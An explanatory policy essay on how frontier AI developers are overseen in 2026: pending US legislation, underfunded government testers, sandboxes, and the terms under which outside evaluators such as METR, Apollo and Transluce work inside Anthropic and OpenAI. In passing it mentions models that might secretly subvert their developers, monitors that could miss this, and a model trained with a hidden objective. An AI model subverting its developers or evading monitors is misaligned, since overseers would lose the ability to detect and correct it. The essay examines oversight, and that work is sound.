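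WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) explains that a new under secretary of commerce would license the organisations that carry out these reviews. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development only in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk". This is a high bar, since few officials would have called the warning signs before the Hugging Face attack an imminent catastrophe.

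Fathom (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for licensed private verifiers, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to intervene earlier. It approves of the power to revoke the licence of a verifier whose work turns out to be poor. That would give verifiers a reason to be careful, though officials might discover carelessness only after an accident.

The bill won't pass in its present form this year unless Congress moves very fast. Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November, but by 1 December Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. It would also require disclosure and audits when a company uses AI to build better AI with little human involvement.

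Any bill that hasn't passed will lapse when a new Congress meets in January. Democrats will then control both chambers, and *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* (Keith, 2026) predicts that the committee handling the bill will get a Democratic chairman. That improves the prospects for Trahan's version. But with 56 seats in the Senate, Democrats will be four short of the 60 usually needed to end debate, and the president could veto the bill.

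Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a more demanding set of proposals on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls them an early outline for legislation. They have five parts, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期* (2026) sets out in detail:

- Developers would assess risks when they begin training a new frontier model and when their staff start using it, as well as before its public release. They would have to disclose major incidents.
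- Public bodies, or third parties they approve, would test models and audit developers. If the risk to society was unacceptable, the authorities could block a release or stop training and use inside the company.
- Independent evaluators would have access similar to an employee's.
- After a large increase in capability, a developer would wait about 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve the next one, and the authorities could extend the wait.
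- Models above a given level of capability would have to meet matching standards of safety and security, or the authorities could stop their training or release.

The power to act before release is the most important difference from the FRONTIER Act as introduced, because it doesn't depend on an imminent catastrophe. This power also goes much further than testing a finished model. Amodei wants states to remain free to set stricter rules in most areas, and would keep companies liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they followed the regulations.

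None of this is law, though Anthropic has started to follow some of it voluntarily. It has postponed the main training of its next model from November to January at the earliest. It is also trying out a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model in research meant to make the next generation more capable. That is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei proposes for everyone. thezvi supports most of the proposals but doubts that risk reports and audits will have "teeth", because a company could follow the wording but not the spirit. Representative Greg Casar thinks the proposals are far too weak. He and Senator Bernie Sanders want a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

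### Who would do the checking

The US centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to AP. If an employee costs $250,000 a year including overheads, $10 million pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for computers. The NRC's resident inspectors alone number more than three times that.

Government pay limits make it hard to hire the right people even when there is funding. The ordinary US federal pay scale stops just below $200,000, and leading AI companies can offer experienced researchers several times as much. Government work can still attract them for other reasons. Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, gave up his Anthropic shares and moved across the country to run CAISI in April 2026. The White House pushed him out after four days, reportedly because of his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration.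 His replacement left within months, and the head of the centre's parent agency has been filling in since.

The Burns case shows how hard it is to find an expert with no ties to the AI companies. Robin Bloomfield, a safety consultant who has worked in nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that people with the necessary skills will probably have had some contact with the companies. Officials also leave government to join them. Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025. There is no evidence that this affected her decisions in government, but such moves invite the same suspicion that Beim had about bank examiners.

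Governments could borrow engineers from frontier developers for a year or two. A seconded engineer would know which logs to ask for, but she might hesitate to criticise the people who will decide her next promotion. It would be safer for her to train the government's own inspectors and stay out of any case involving her employer or its competitors.

Money and staff would not solve every technical problem. Sayash Kapoor, who studies AI evaluation, told AP that there is no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. He pointed out that an agent may book the correct flight but make a serious mistake in the process, so checking the final result isn't enough. This is another reason to give inspectors records of what agents did inside the company, in addition to the model itself.

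### What regulatory sandboxes can show

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests a new product under a regulator's supervision, often with some rules relaxed. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened an influential one for financial technology in 2016. The EU's AI Act requires member states to provide sandboxes for AI. Companies that follow the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith don't face fines under the Act, but they remain liable for any damage they cause to others.

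The best-known evidence is about investment. Giulio Cornelli and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements found in 2020 that companies entering the British sandbox raised about 15% more capital over the next two years, and that their chance of raising any capital rose by about half. Investors may see admission as a sign that the company is sound or that the regulator will approve its product. Neither finding shows that customers were safer.

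Sandboxes could still help regulators learn how a technology works, which is roughly what Suleyman and Bhaskar want. But they suit a start-up testing a medical chatbot on a limited number of users better than a frontier developer whose model can do damage before it has any users. A useful trial of whether sandboxes improve safety would compare faults in sandbox products with faults in similar products that companies launched without supervision.

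### Should access depend on goodwill?

The argument for voluntary access is that companies can give testers they trust more access than a law could easily specify. An engineer who trusts the testers can answer a question in five minutes, without a lawyer reading every message. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of the computer an agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. California got far less information from OpenAI through subpoenas, if the state's complaint is accurate.

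But a company that gives access voluntarily can also withdraw it. A tester who needs the next model in six months has a reason to soften this month's report, and the public can't see what was left out. The company also controls the timetable. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that companies "have all the bargaining power" over outside evaluators, and that only legal mandates can change this. He was mostly talking about private evaluators, but a public body with no legal right to a model is in much the same position. Even Amodei, as quoted by thezvi, writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

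In America, politicians rather than companies stopped CAISI from publishing, which complicates this argument. OpenAI defended the centre in talks with the administration and later asked for more funding for it. A law that forced companies to hand over their models would not have prevented the block on publishing. The centre would also need a director whom the White House couldn't remove in four days, and a legal duty to publish its main findings after a fixed delay.

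Legal requirements can be combined with voluntary cooperation. A law could guarantee the testers a minimum level of access, such as 20 working days with each new model before the company's staff use it widely, along with the records of the company's own tests. Companies could offer more, and most would probably continue to help with technical questions. If a company stopped helping after a critical report, the testers' work would be slower and more annoying, but they would still have the model and the records.

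## Can outside evaluators working inside an AI company stay independent?

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both signed contracts with embedded evaluators, members of outside organisations who work inside an AI company to assess its safety. No law required this. The evaluators don't answer to a regulator or to the company's managers, and the best contracts protect their right to publish bad news. But the companies choose the evaluators and decide how much they see. An experiment with pollution auditors in India suggests that this matters a lot, because the auditors became far more honest when the factories no longer chose and paid them.

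### From two promises to a negotiation

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting independent evaluators work inside the company. He said they should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would do the same and give its evaluators "employee-like access".

Apollo Research, a British organisation that studies whether AI models deceive the people who run them, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that evaluators should work inside AI companies. It says tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on procedures and norms that an evaluator can't learn about by questioning the model, such as whether monitoring covers every use of it and how staff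 respond to worrying behaviour.

The companies then had to turn their promises into contracts. On 22 September OpenAI published four areas that it wanted assessors to test and seven principles for their work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles included time for a company to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it. This is normal practice for security flaws, since early publication can help an attacker. It is harder to justify when the finding is that managers ignored a warning, because the company can't fix that in the same way and might want to delay publication.

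Evaluators set out their own minimum conditions that month in an open letter about conflicts of interest. They asked for control over their findings, broad access to the companies, and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed the letter, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the negotiations, that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. One of the sources said that by 8 October Anthropic had shifted its position in talks with some evaluators.

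Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports, but that it would remove confidential information and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Neither reply contradicts the account of what the companies wanted on 5 October.

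### METR, SecureBio and Accenture at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. Six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

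Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require redactions in narrow categories that both agreed on beforehand, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. These terms come close to what Amodei promised. The main exception is architecture, which Anthropic withholds because evaluators may also work for its competitors. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company will generally try to share even this, after internal approval, when the matter is important enough. The six evaluators must also keep their work from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

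Anthropic is setting up three tiers of outside evaluators, and METR is in the highest. Those in the middle tier receive less information but have similar publication rights. Those in the lowest carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it may give SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards.

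It makes some sense to try out a new evaluator before trusting it with everything. But an evaluator that needs the company's approval to publish is under editorial control, and one hoping to move to a higher tier has a reason to make its first report agreeable to the company.

The arrangement with Accenture, a large consulting company, raises a different problem because Accenture makes money by helping other companies use AI. In December 2025, it and Anthropic announced a joint business group to bring Claude to large companies, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

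Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture, Faculty's parent company, has annual revenue of about $70 billion, so it could survive without Anthropic. But an Accenture consultant who has just persuaded a bank to install Claude would not welcome a Faculty report that Claude is unsafe. Evaluators are useful only if people can trust their reports, as Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters, so Faculty would be better placed to evaluate a company whose products Accenture doesn't sell.

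### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a different task:

- Apollo is studying whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR is looking for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards), including behaviour that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to let METR test its monitoring again.
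- Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, is checking how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating for rewards.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, is monitoring training runs and helping to correct faults.

The table compares the main terms with METR's at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | What it may see | Time or scope | What the company may redact | Can the evaluator disclose redactions? |
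|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Most of what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except for architecture, customer data and privileged information | From October 2026 | Narrow categories agreed in advance | Yes, and it can dispute them publicly |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Agreed code, data, training records and versions of models, and approved employees | Six people for four months | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Yes, including how they affect its conclusions |
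| METR at OpenAI | Samples of models, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | One run in the first phase | Confidential information | Yes, if they are major |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | Six weeks from early December | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Yes, if they meaningfully affect its conclusions |
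| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | No fixed period announced | Confidential information | Yes, if they are major |

These rights allow an evaluator to disclose redactions but don't require it to. METR and Transluce have promised to describe the limits of their work. Transluce will also list what further access it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and a workspace. METR has long had a policy of not charging developers for evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits.

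Goodfire is the hardest of the four to see as an independent assessor. It works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked much like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Debugging OpenAI's models may well make them safer, but a company that helps repair a model shouldn't also certify it.

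Transluce can test at least one model that only OpenAI's staff use, but it has agreed not to publish any results about such models. This restriction could matter more than redactions, because the Hugging Face attack mostly involved an unreleased research model. If Transluce found similar behaviour in another one, it couldn't tell the public. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which gives people other than the managers a chance to act, though the committee isn't independent of OpenAI.

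### What Apollo may repeat

Apollo's contract has an unusual rule about conversations with OpenAI employees. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to freely, although Apollo can suggest names. Apollo can't publish what these employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions.

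Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team dismissed 30 alerts in one week because a training run was late. Apollo finds the 30 dismissals in the monitoring records, so it can publish the number. But the records say only "false positive" and don't mention the deadline, so Apollo needs OpenAI to confirm the reason. If OpenAI refuses, readers learn that staff dismissed some alerts and that Apollo couldn't get a statement on something, and they have to guess the rest.

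The rule lets OpenAI keep even a true statement out of the report, because the company doesn't have to show that the statement is false. There is a reasonable case for the rule, since one engineer may have misunderstood what she saw and a company should be able to correct a mistake before the report is published. But asking the company for a response would be enough for that.

The rule probably does little harm to findings about models, because models leave transcripts and other data. It does more harm to findings about safety culture. Production pressure, fear of a manager, and the habit of ignoring a noisy alarm often leave no record except in what people say.

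### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

Many researchers think the scheme falls well short of what Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that the assessors have narrow tasks, that only two of them seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI fired in October, called the promise of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to quietly walk back.

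The evaluators' own descriptions support the critics. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less expansive than METR had proposed, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) Apollo argued in September for access equivalent to an employee's but accepted much less in November. Apollo called the pilot an ambitious first step, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

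OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. This is a fair defence of starting small, but it doesn't address the criticism that Altman promised more. OpenAI has instead linked the programme to the White House accord, which calls for independent assessment but doesn't specify how much access assessors should get. Mowshowitz thinks the programme may satisfy the accord and still break Altman's promise, but that people should be glad it exists, since nobody forced OpenAI to do it.

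The argument became public in early December, when Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI was treating the whole evaluation as covering "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, accused him of misrepresenting the initial access and of trying to influence decisions while talks continued. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), Chen said that the assessors had access to OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, with transcripts, monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more.

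Both men could be describing the same access. The largest run is still one part of one model's training. Whether that is enough depends on which of four claims Apollo is testing:

1. Training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control.
2. Strong tests do not provoke models into subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion while staff were using them.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any subversion.

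Records of one large run are good evidence on the first claim for that model. They provide almost no evidence on the third, for which Apollo would need records of how OpenAI's staff have used its models. OpenAI could still provide those records later, because Apollo planned to work in two stages and OpenAI had described the access only for the first stage. Nightingale expects Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

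Neither side has publicly named a request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't tell how much Apollo is missing. But three weeks into the pilot, they know there is a dispute because Apollo had insisted on the right to explain the limits of its work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) called this right essential. If the contract had kept the terms secret, December would have been calmer, but the report would have been less trustworthy.

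### The report on Anthropic's speed

METR's November 2026 report on the speed of Anthropic's research was an early test of what evaluators can achieve with access to a company. It came out the month after METR's staff moved into Anthropic. Anthropic was using AI to significantly speed up the development of its models, and the news worried people who fear that AI systems will soon build more powerful successors with little human help.

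Outsiders can see how well Claude writes a program, but they would struggle to tell from the finished model how many experiments Anthropic's researchers ran last month or how often Claude chose the next one. Anthropic can publish such figures, but it has an interest in how they look, since a high figure may appeal to investors but not to regulators.

Redactions also make it much harder to understand the speed of research. Anthropic defends withholding information on the grounds that some of it could help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". Both concerns are legitimate, but readers need information about computing power to work out why research has sped up.

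Evaluators might find that a company now needs four months for work that used to take twelve, and attribute half of the change to AI and half to a large purchase of chips. If the company redacts the number of chips, readers can still learn that research is three times as fast, but they can't check the explanation. The explanation matters because a company has to pay for each additional chip, whereas AI that speeds up its own development could produce gains that lead to further gains.

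Public objections to redactions help because they let METR tell readers which conclusion has lost some of its evidence. Another evaluator with the same access could help more by reading the unredacted version and confirming that the missing evidence supports that conclusion. Anthropic wouldn't have to share the redacted numbers with its competitors to do this.

### What changed when factories stopped choosing their auditors

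The best evidence on whether auditors can stay honest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Large polluting factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report them to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported too many violations could expect to lose the customer.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different system on 473 factories over two years, and published the results in 2013. They randomly chose about half of the factories for the new system and left the rest as they were. For the chosen half, they made four changes:

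- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to pay for proper measurements.
- Independent engineers returned to a random sample of the factories and measured the same chimneys and pipes again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers' readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59%. Suspiciously many of their readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from removing dishonest auditors.

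The factories also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group. If emissions followed a bell curve, that would move a typical factory from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. The reductions came mainly from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from an honest report.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so the separate effect of each is unknown. AI evaluators may also care more about their subject than the Gujarati auditors did, and they have a public reputation to lose. But the experiment was a randomised trial within a real audit system and measured actual pollution, so it is much stronger evidence about auditors' incentives than any single AI evaluator's record.

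### The AI contracts by the same standard

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Each Transluce employee also needs OpenAI's approval to work on its premises, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is necessary, but both companies still choose who evaluates them, and that kind of choice corrupted the old audit system in Gujarat. Random assignment would be difficult with so few qualified organisations, but a public body could pick an evaluator from a short list each year and let the developer reject it only for a documented conflict of interest.

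The companies have handled fees better. If Transluce and METR take no payment, neither loses income by writing a harsh report. But they also value access, because they can't do this research anywhere else. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that their privileged access "comes at a cost".

METR and Redwood Research have acknowledged this kind of pressure. They stood by their findings on the Hugging Face attack and praised the access they eventually got, but said that worry about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. This pressure did not depend on threats or offers of money, and a legal right to return would remove more of it than a larger fee would.

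Anthropic says there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. A common fund would help organisations that need the money. Developers could pay into it in proportion to the computing power they use, and someone other than the developers could decide which evaluators receive funding. Accenture's billion-dollar investment alongside Anthropic is nearly the opposite arrangement.

No contract provides for a second team to repeat a sample of the first team's work, as the engineers did in Gujarat. OpenAI may get a similar check by accident. If METR and Apollo are both studying its largest training run, they can compare findings where their tasks overlap, provided their confidentiality terms allow it.

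Rewarding accuracy is the hardest part to copy, because there is usually no correct answer to compare an AI evaluator's findings with. A company could create one by training a model to have a known fault and asking evaluators to find it. Anthropic's researchers tried this in 2025 with a model that had a hidden objective. Three of four teams found it. The fourth did not, and it was the only team that couldn't inspect the model's inner workings or training data. Four teams are too few to prove much, but such a test is an inexpensive way to check whether an evaluator is competent and has enough access. An outside body should choose the fault, so that the company can't pick one it knows evaluators will catch.

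The auditors in Gujarat also reported to a regulator that could close a factory or cut off its electricity. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners inside large banks, but admits the comparison isn't perfect. Bank examiners belong to a regulator that can issue orders. METR can publish a finding that a training run is dangerous, but it can't stop the run. Experts appointed by the EU's AI Office under the AI Act would have a regulator's backing, and they wouldn't need the company's invitation to come back.
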